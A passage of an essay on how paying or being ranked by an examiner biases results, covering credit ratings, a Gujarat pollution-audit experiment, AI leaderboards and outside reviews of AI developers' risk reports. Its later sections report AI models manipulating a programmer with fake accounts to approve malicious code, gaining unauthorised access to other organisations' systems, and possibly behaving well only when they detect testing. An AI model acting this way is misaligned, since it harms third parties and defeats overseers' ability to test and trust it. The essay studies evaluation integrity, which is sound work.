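| Five jobs | Boom | 5 | 4.5% | 111 fees |

The figures are invented, but the pattern fits some of the evidence that Bolton and colleagues cite. Agencies rated the largest issuers of complex securities more favourably, and their ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

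Inflated ratings are most profitable if some investors take them at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these investors include pension fund managers, whose pay depends little on how their investments turn out, and managers who are only allowed to buy highly rated bonds. An office manager who has to justify buying an AI model may be in a similar position, because a high place on a leaderboard helps defend the choice even if the model later disappoints.

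### Shopping among honest agencies

Rating shopping can make ratings too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp consider agencies that each make an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer asks several of them for a rating, and by chance some come out too high and others too low. The issuer then pays for the most favourable one and leaves the rest unpublished, so investors see a rating that is too high on average.

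Issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. Suppose an asset deserves 70 points out of 100. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the better of two ratings will average 70.6, so the issuer gains little by shopping. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the better of two will average 75.6 and the best of three 78.5. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings inflation appeared so late, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argue that assets had become more complex, which gave issuers a wider range of ratings to choose from.

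Publishing only the highest of several agencies' ratings inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of several benchmark runs, but it is harder for the examiner to notice. Each agency rates the asset once, and its ratings are accurate on average when the unpublished ones are included, but the published ones are too high.

Shopping also rewards lenient agencies even when no client asks for leniency. Suppose one of two agencies rates everything 5 points higher than the other, and both have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lenient agency will give the higher rating, and so win the business, about 64% of the time. The stricter agency may conclude that its standards are too strict for the market.

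Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a second rating, though it could give investors more information, also gives the issuer another chance at a flattering result. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitting that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay in advance, regardless of the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still pay for several and publish only the best. They therefore want agencies to disclose every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an issuer could guess which agency would be lenient and go only to that one. Payment in advance may also weaken an agency's incentive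 to invest in accurate methods, so they suggest that regulators oversee those methods.

### What the evidence from credit ratings supports

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested how competition affected corporate bond ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare industries.

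In industries where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher but less informative ratings. In one analysis of Standard & Poor's ratings, when Fitch's share was low, firms with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch was strong, so the decline wasn't simply because default had become harder to predict.

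Shopping probably doesn't explain this result. The two older agencies rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers almost never dropped them for Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think the result fits better with agencies having less incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that expects smaller profits has less to lose from a damaged reputation, which means a lower ρ in the formula.

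Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute part of the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This undermines the claim that competition inflated ratings but doesn't directly bear on the evidence that they became worse at predicting defaults, so the harm from competition is uncertain.

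*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain some disagreement, but not why the gap grew with the money involved.

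Griffin and Tang found a similar split inside a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debt. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. According to Bolton and colleagues, Griffin and Tang also found that agencies often adjusted the results of their statistical models, usually upwards, before settling on a rating.

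### An experiment with 473 factories

Unlike these studies, an experiment by Duflo and colleagues changed who paid the examiner and observed the results. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor every year, who visited three times, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the regulator.

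The system had safeguards. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm couldn't stay with the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

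The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
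- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically within two weeks. These were the backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

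Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system. Auditors' reports could then be compared with the colleges' measurements, taken at the same place soon afterwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

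| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

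Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, where the plant had no say in the auditors' appointment or pay. The firms used the same people, training and equipment under both systems, so a more honest pool of auditors can't explain the difference. Character and competence therefore can't account for most of the false reports.

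That comparison uses only the auditors' reports, because backchecks weren't available for every plant. In the smaller sample with backchecks, the same-firm estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

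The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. There weren't enough plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work despite the backchecks. And random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

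Accuracy pay began only in the second year. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the reformed system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also note that the backcheckers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

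### Arena's paying customers

Arena began as a student project at Berkeley. Before it had anything to sell, Arena, then called LMArena, wrote that it hadn't fully worked out a business model but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analysis of how people respond to a model, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

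Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the service reached $100 million in annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) in June 2026, more than three times the figure in December. Arena's customers pay for what they use, so its income could fall quickly if a few of them bought fewer tests.

Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, thinks Arena's income probably comes from a few large customers, including leading AI developers. It infers this from how fast that income has grown, so the estimate is uncertain. If Sacra is right, Arena gets much of its income from companies it ranks, like a rating agency with a few big clients.

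These companies can choose another evaluator. Scale AI launched a rival ranking in the same month as Arena's paid service, based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Sacra estimates that Design Arena, another competitor, reached about $60 million in annualised revenue by July 2026, mostly from leading AI developers. Even if all these rankings are honest, a developer can advertise the one that places its model highest.

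Arena has a reasonable defence. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to rank every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", to keep the leaderboard free and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, describes the site as "free and independent" and the revenue as a durable basis for its mission. A site with no income would struggle to collect tens of millions of votes.

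The arrangement also differs from credit ratings in ways that favour Arena. A developer doesn't pay for its public rank and can't pay to keep a bad one off the leaderboard. Visitors decide who wins each contest, so the developer has no analyst to persuade. A developer that buys a private evaluation usually wants accurate results, because it can't fix a weakness that the report omits, while a bond issuer has much less use for an accurate bad rating.

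The conflict is therefore mostly about the public leaderboard, where a customer would prefer a high rank. Users vote on the winners, but Arena makes other decisions that affect the ranking. Under the policy LMArena published in May 2025, it filtered out suspicious votes and low-quality data, removed very common questions, and decided which models appeared more often and when to retire them. It also let developers test unreleased models in private, the practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. Each decision can be sensible, but a company that depends on a few customers has a reason to favour them when a decision is close.

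Reputation restrains Arena, as it does a rating agency, because Arena's paid service would be worth little if people stopped believing the leaderboard. But a bond eventually defaults or gets repaid, which gives investors some check on its rating. No similar event reveals that a model ranks three places too high. Because an inflated ranking is less likely to be exposed, exposure would have to do more damage to be an equal deterrent.

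### What evidence would show bias

High rankings for Arena's customers would not be evidence of bias, since the richest developers can afford both the best models and the most evaluations. Comparing a developer's models before and after it became a customer wouldn't help much either, because the developer could have used the service's feedback, as intended, to build a model that voters like better.

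A better test would follow models that don't change. Suppose a developer becomes a customer in March, and over the next three months the rating of a model it released in January rises by 12 points, while ratings of similar models from companies that aren't customers rise by 3. The model didn't change, so the extra 9 points must come from chance, a shift in what visitors ask or prefer, or Arena's decisions. If the same thing happened with many customers who signed up at different times, the first two explanations would become much less likely. To run this test, a researcher would need to know who Arena's customers are and when they signed.

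LMArena said that from July 2025 it would publish all the votes used for the public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce it. Publishing these votes guards against calculations that favour a customer, but it can't show whether the site discarded votes unfairly, because the discarded votes aren't included. If LMArena also released those, with the reason for each exclusion, outsiders could check whether removing them helped customers more than other companies.

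The closest equivalent of a backcheck would be for another organisation to repeat a random sample of Arena's contests with its own voters. Arena's score minus the second score would correspond to the gap between an auditor's reading and the backcheck in Gujarat. The two groups of voters might have different tastes, but that matters less when comparing the average gap for customers' models with the average gap for other models.

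Such a test would need to cover many models. With 3,000 votes from each organisation, the gap for one model has a standard error of about 9 rating points, so an advantage of 10 points could easily be chance. With 20 models from customers and 20 from other companies, the standard error of the difference between the two averages falls to about 2.8 points, so the test could detect an advantage of about 6 points or more.

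The evidence of bias would be even stronger if the advantage grew with the amount a customer spent, as the gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings did. If the advantage stayed near zero even for the largest customers, that would be good evidence for Arena's claim of neutrality.

### Who else could pay

Other sources of money would free an examiner from depending on the developers it ranks, but each would create a different interest.

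| Who pays | Advantage | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI models | They want to know which model works | Results go to subscribers first, and tests concentrate on what the largest subscribers do |
| Governments | Developers can't take their business elsewhere | Officials may favour domestic companies or results that support their policies |
| Foundations and donors | The results can be free to everyone | Donors choose the subjects they care about and can withdraw |
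| Developers, through a common pool | No developer can reward or dismiss its own examiner | Whoever runs the pool decides which tests get money |

Users could pay the examiner instead, since they benefit from accurate scores. But an examiner that depends on subscriptions can't give its results away, at least at first, so small buyers and the public lose access. Users also don't always want accuracy. A company that has already built its products around one model may prefer that model to score well, much as an investor who owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded.

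Paying evaluators from a common pool has the best evidence behind it, because the Gujarat reform used one. Developers would pay into the pool according to their size, and an administrator would assign evaluators at random for a fixed fee. A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests without notice, and the first would earn more if the results agreed. A new evaluator may need months to learn how to get good performance from a complicated system, so assignments could last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields like financial auditing where learning about a client is expensive.

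Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the backchecker both measured a physical quantity, and the law already specified which quantities mattered. Two AI evaluators who run the same slanted benchmark can honestly report the same misleading score and both earn the bonus from the pool, so someone without a stake would also have to choose the benchmark. If the bonus depended only on matching the final number, evaluators might even avoid better methods for fear of differing from the backcheck.

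The pool would also need the backing of someone with the authority to make developers use it. The Gujarat plants accepted their assigned auditors because the regulator required it, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure. If developers could leave a voluntary pool whenever they disliked a result, they could use the threat of leaving to regain much of the influence the pool was supposed to remove.

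## When the developer gains from a low score

A developer that threatens to leave a common pool usually objects to a score that is too low, but in tests of dangerous abilities it would object to a high one. These tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Related tests check for misconduct, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. A high score can delay a launch, require the developer to pay for stronger safeguards or bring the model under stricter rules.

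Most methods of inflating a score have a counterpart that lowers it. A developer can use a basic scaffold, allow a single attempt at each task, set a short time limit or test an early version of the model. If it runs a test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too low. Lowering a score takes less work than inflating it, which usually requires an extra step such as training on similar questions. A team can get a misleadingly low score just because it stopped trying early, which a busy team may do without meaning to.

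### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may not have brought it out. Suppose experts think there is an even chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If it does, the test reveals the ability with probability d, and if it doesn't, the model always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

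(1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Effort put into the test | Chance of revealing the ability (d) | Chance that a model that failed has it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 9% |
| Moderate | 50% | 33% |
| Slight | 20% | 44% |

If a thorough test finds nothing, the estimated chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 9%. If the developer made little effort, the estimate should fall only to 44%. The developer can truthfully announce in both cases that the model failed the test, so a reader who wrongly assumes the test was thorough will settle on the lower figure.

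The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model succeeds at a task in 3% of independent attempts, it will fail ten in a row about 74% of the time, but it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A tester who stops after ten attempts will therefore usually miss an ability that a patient criminal could use, as long as the failed attempts don't give the criminal away.

Scaffolds can also have a large effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with one scaffold and 78% with another. If these had been scores on a test of dangerous abilities, and a safety rule applied to models scoring above 50%, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the rule applied to this model.

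In tests for misconduct, a model may also behave well because it notices that it is being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harmful work unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities might be stronger, or that models might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Either would make its test results too reassuring.

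XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation, but the test results alone fit both.

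A search for past misconduct can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of its models' work) and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, so the outside review helped uncover it before METR had read the transcripts.

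Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It is much better evidence than the July scan. Finding the four again was a useful check, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the four known incidents may have been easier to find than any that remain.

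### A missing answer counted as a no

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey also had too few respondents and answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

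A negative answer presumably made the model look less capable, so the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion. In a survey of 20 people, one answer would change the result by five percentage points. One such error is weak evidence of bias, because careless people make mistakes in both directions. To detect bias, a reviewer would have to collect many errors from several risk reports and check whether most made the models look safer.

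METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An interested party's conclusion can therefore be right even when its evidence is inadequate, but readers need other evidence to know that.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and published a second review of the planned changes. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not made public. METR did not examine whether the company had good reasons to withhold it.

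### METR's reviews in October and November

Anthropic's August report argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

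The conclusion therefore depends on the kind of evidence that weak elicitation distorts. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, a test that underestimates their abilities also underestimates the risk. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

They could read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to leave the examples out, but the omission also made its safeguards look better.

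In November, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

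| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | Speed of Anthropic's AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any of it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

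The review with the stricter terms had no redactions, while the one with better terms had many. Reviewers who see more confidential material have more to leave out, so the amount of redaction is a poor guide to an evaluator's independence.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason for the redactions was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

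METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

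Outsiders can't fully reproduce the estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that the new one includes models Anthropic hasn't released. He infers that METR had stronger evidence than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still have disagreed.

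Two versions of Anthropic's August report show how wording can favour a low figure. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet" a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

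Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. But if the estimate had a standard error of 0.1, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure was above 2, which "not yet" doesn't convey. In Anthropic's defence, the private report also said its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for research automation. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

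Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a figure showing faster research could impress investors, but it could also bring stricter precautions. These competing incentives make it hard to correct for the company's stake, because a reader has to know which result it preferred.

### What the developer still controls

An outside evaluator can test a model thoroughly only if the developer lets it. Independent auditors usually have access only to a model's public interface and rarely see its training data or code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The public version may have safeguards that hide an ability from the auditor but not from a criminal who gets around them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members considerable discretion.

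Access can be much better than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary on the website backlist, says that METR could test internal models and read their written reasoning. But all four companies agreed to this, and a company that expected bad results could have declined.

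The developer can also limit the time available for testing. METR's *Updates* lists two tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system in March 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests found new weaknesses, so even a short test can be valuable, but if they had found nothing, they would have been weak evidence that the systems were sound.

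Confidentiality protects the developer and makes the evaluator's access possible, but it reduces the number of people who can check the work. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A colleague who might have suggested a better way to elicit a dangerous ability may therefore never hear about the test.

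Publication rights affect what the public learns after an evaluation. In METR's pilot, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. Sato, who works at METR, states that the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't confirm this, but it is more useful than no account at all, because an evaluator that must hide the existence of redactions can't warn readers when they matter.

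Developers can also refuse to invite an evaluator back. An evaluator that doesn't depend on a developer for money may still depend on it for access to the models it evaluates. METR is funded by donations, and it received commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic couldn't have threatened METR's income the way a factory could threaten its auditor's, but it could have refused to let METR return.

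Some evidence suggests that Anthropic didn't punish criticism. METR published its harsh review of the February report in May and was working inside Anthropic by August. It published another critical review in October, nine days before that work ended. But this is only one evaluator and one developer. There would be no such record if an evaluator softened its findings to stay welcome, or if a developer never invited a strict evaluator.

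Finally, the developer can offer jobs. AI companies and evaluation organisations recruit people with similar skills, so an evaluator may be assessing a future employer. This gives them a reason to be agreeable even if their organisation has none.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Some evaluators have tried to limit these pressures by agreeing on common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Under its conditions, AI companies must not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on their findings. The evaluators must have full editorial control and disclose potential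 conflicts of interest.

METR used the checklist from AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, in its assessment of Anthropic. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the Forum's independence, examined the standard in December. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he quotes several of its clauses and argues that they leave large gaps.

One question in the checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that people could answer no even if they left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it or received a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

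He is right about that question and has examples. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, but the checklist recorded "No". Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the pilot study that covered OpenAI, but the checklist for that study didn't mention the earlier job.

The standard also has a general requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job negotiation with the company under examination surely qualifies. The specific question didn't cover the talks, but METR disclosed them anyway, and its list of disclosures is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A less careful organisation could have answered no to the question and disclosed nothing more. A look-back period would cover former employees and consultants, and a separate question would cover job talks.

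Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict. A person who hopes to join a company may treat it gently without noticing, as the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues did with their clients. METR's findings don't look especially gentle, since METR concluded that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration. But nobody can know what the same team would have written without the job talks.

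Bak-Coleman also objects to the AEF-1 clause requiring that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", because it doesn't mention control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026.

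The wording does leave this gap, but the example is weaker than it may seem. Investing in Goodfire doesn't necessarily give Anthropic control of it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't establish whether it does. If Anthropic still holds the shares, another clause would require Goodfire to disclose them. The Forum's September letter is also broader than the clause, because it rules out ownership or governance by any leading AI company. It's unclear whether a small shareholding counts as ownership, so the Forum could usefully set a limit.

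A competitor's stake would also push the result in the opposite direction. Anthropic might benefit if an assessor found OpenAI's models dangerous, whereas OpenAI would usually prefer a reassuring report. We can't assume the two conflicts cancel out, since nobody knows how large either is. Bak-Coleman points to a rule from two American heart associations that lets an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with ties to a competitor do technical work without deciding the conclusions.

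Bak-Coleman's remaining objections concern relatives, future access and donors. In an invented example, an evaluator gives his sister his shares in a company before he examines it. No specific question in the checklist would reveal the gift, though the general duty to disclose conflicts might, if the evaluator considered it a conflict. Bak-Coleman argues more convincingly that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage, because a standard that makes evaluators disclose their interests still can't oblige a company to invite a critic back.

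The objection about donors is the broadest. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The conditions in the September letter don't specifically cover this either, since they deal with AI companies' own money and business. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would accept a similar arrangement in the oil industry.

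The comparison is a good argument for disclosing large donors' shareholdings, but it doesn't establish which way the evaluators lean. A donor with shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring results, but many of the charities Bak-Coleman describes were set up to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Those charities may find it easier to justify their work and raise money for it when evaluators report serious dangers. An evaluator could feel both pressures, so readers would need to know the donors' aims as well as their investments.

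Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test to METR. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote it for the staff who work on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman extends it to the whole network of donors and organisations. The wider question is still fair, since a conflict at the top of an organisation can matter as much as one among its staff.

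People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's earlier post by pointing him to AEF-1, which led to the second post. He also expected some to answer that donors had moved their shares into charities or that former AI company employees had sold theirs. Those facts would reduce the financial conflict, but he thinks the structure matters more than any individual's motives. METR's stated policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

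### Who chooses the embedded assessors and auditors

Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, and a plant's owner can't remove them or choose friendlier ones. Goodfire, by contrast, became an assessor through an agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI had to want it there.

The value of such an agreement depends on the terms for payment and dismissal. The Forum's rule against payment that depends on the findings would stop OpenAI from offering a bonus for a good report, but it wouldn't protect an assessor whose contract OpenAI could end at short notice or decline to renew. A fixed term of several years, with a fee that OpenAI had to pay in full, would offer more protection. METR had no fee to lose at Anthropic because donors paid for its staff, but it still needed the company's permission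 to enter.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors might have to apply.

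An AI company that hires its own auditor will normally also pay that auditor and be able to replace it. Factories in Gujarat had the same powers before the reform there, and an AI company that wants to look safe has the same reason they did to prefer a lenient auditor.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks a related question about the accord: who audits the AI auditors? The question is sensible, but Desai has a stake of her own. She runs Schellman, an assessment firm that provides accredited AI assurance services and would gain if the rules required accredited auditors.

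Others have proposed taking the choice of assessor away from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a separate body to provide accreditation, funding and independence, because safety claims now rest on tests by the developers or by firms they select. Tech Policy Press published a plan in which developers would pay into a common fund and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members. The fund could end direct payments from a company to its assessor. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so if it decided who received the money, they would jointly control their assessors.

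The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. In tests for dangerous abilities, this could happen even if the assessors were honest and paid a fixed fee. An assessor who earns the same for two days of work as for two months has little financial reason to keep testing, and the client is also pleased when the assessor quickly finds nothing.

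One remedy would be to pay a second team for each dangerous ability that the first team missed, which would give the second team a reason to elicit the model's best performance. Paying for findings can encourage false ones, but others can check a model's reported success at a task by reproducing it. Taken literally, the Forum's rule against any payment that depends on findings would forbid this reward, even if the money came from a fund that no developer controlled. An exception for successes that a third party had reproduced would keep most of the rule's protection.

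## What a reader can still learn from an interested score

Developers publish many benchmark scores that no outside evaluator has checked, but the scores that evaluators do check are often accurate. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the published scores of eight models released between 2023 and 2025. Each was the best model it had tested from a different developer.

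| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
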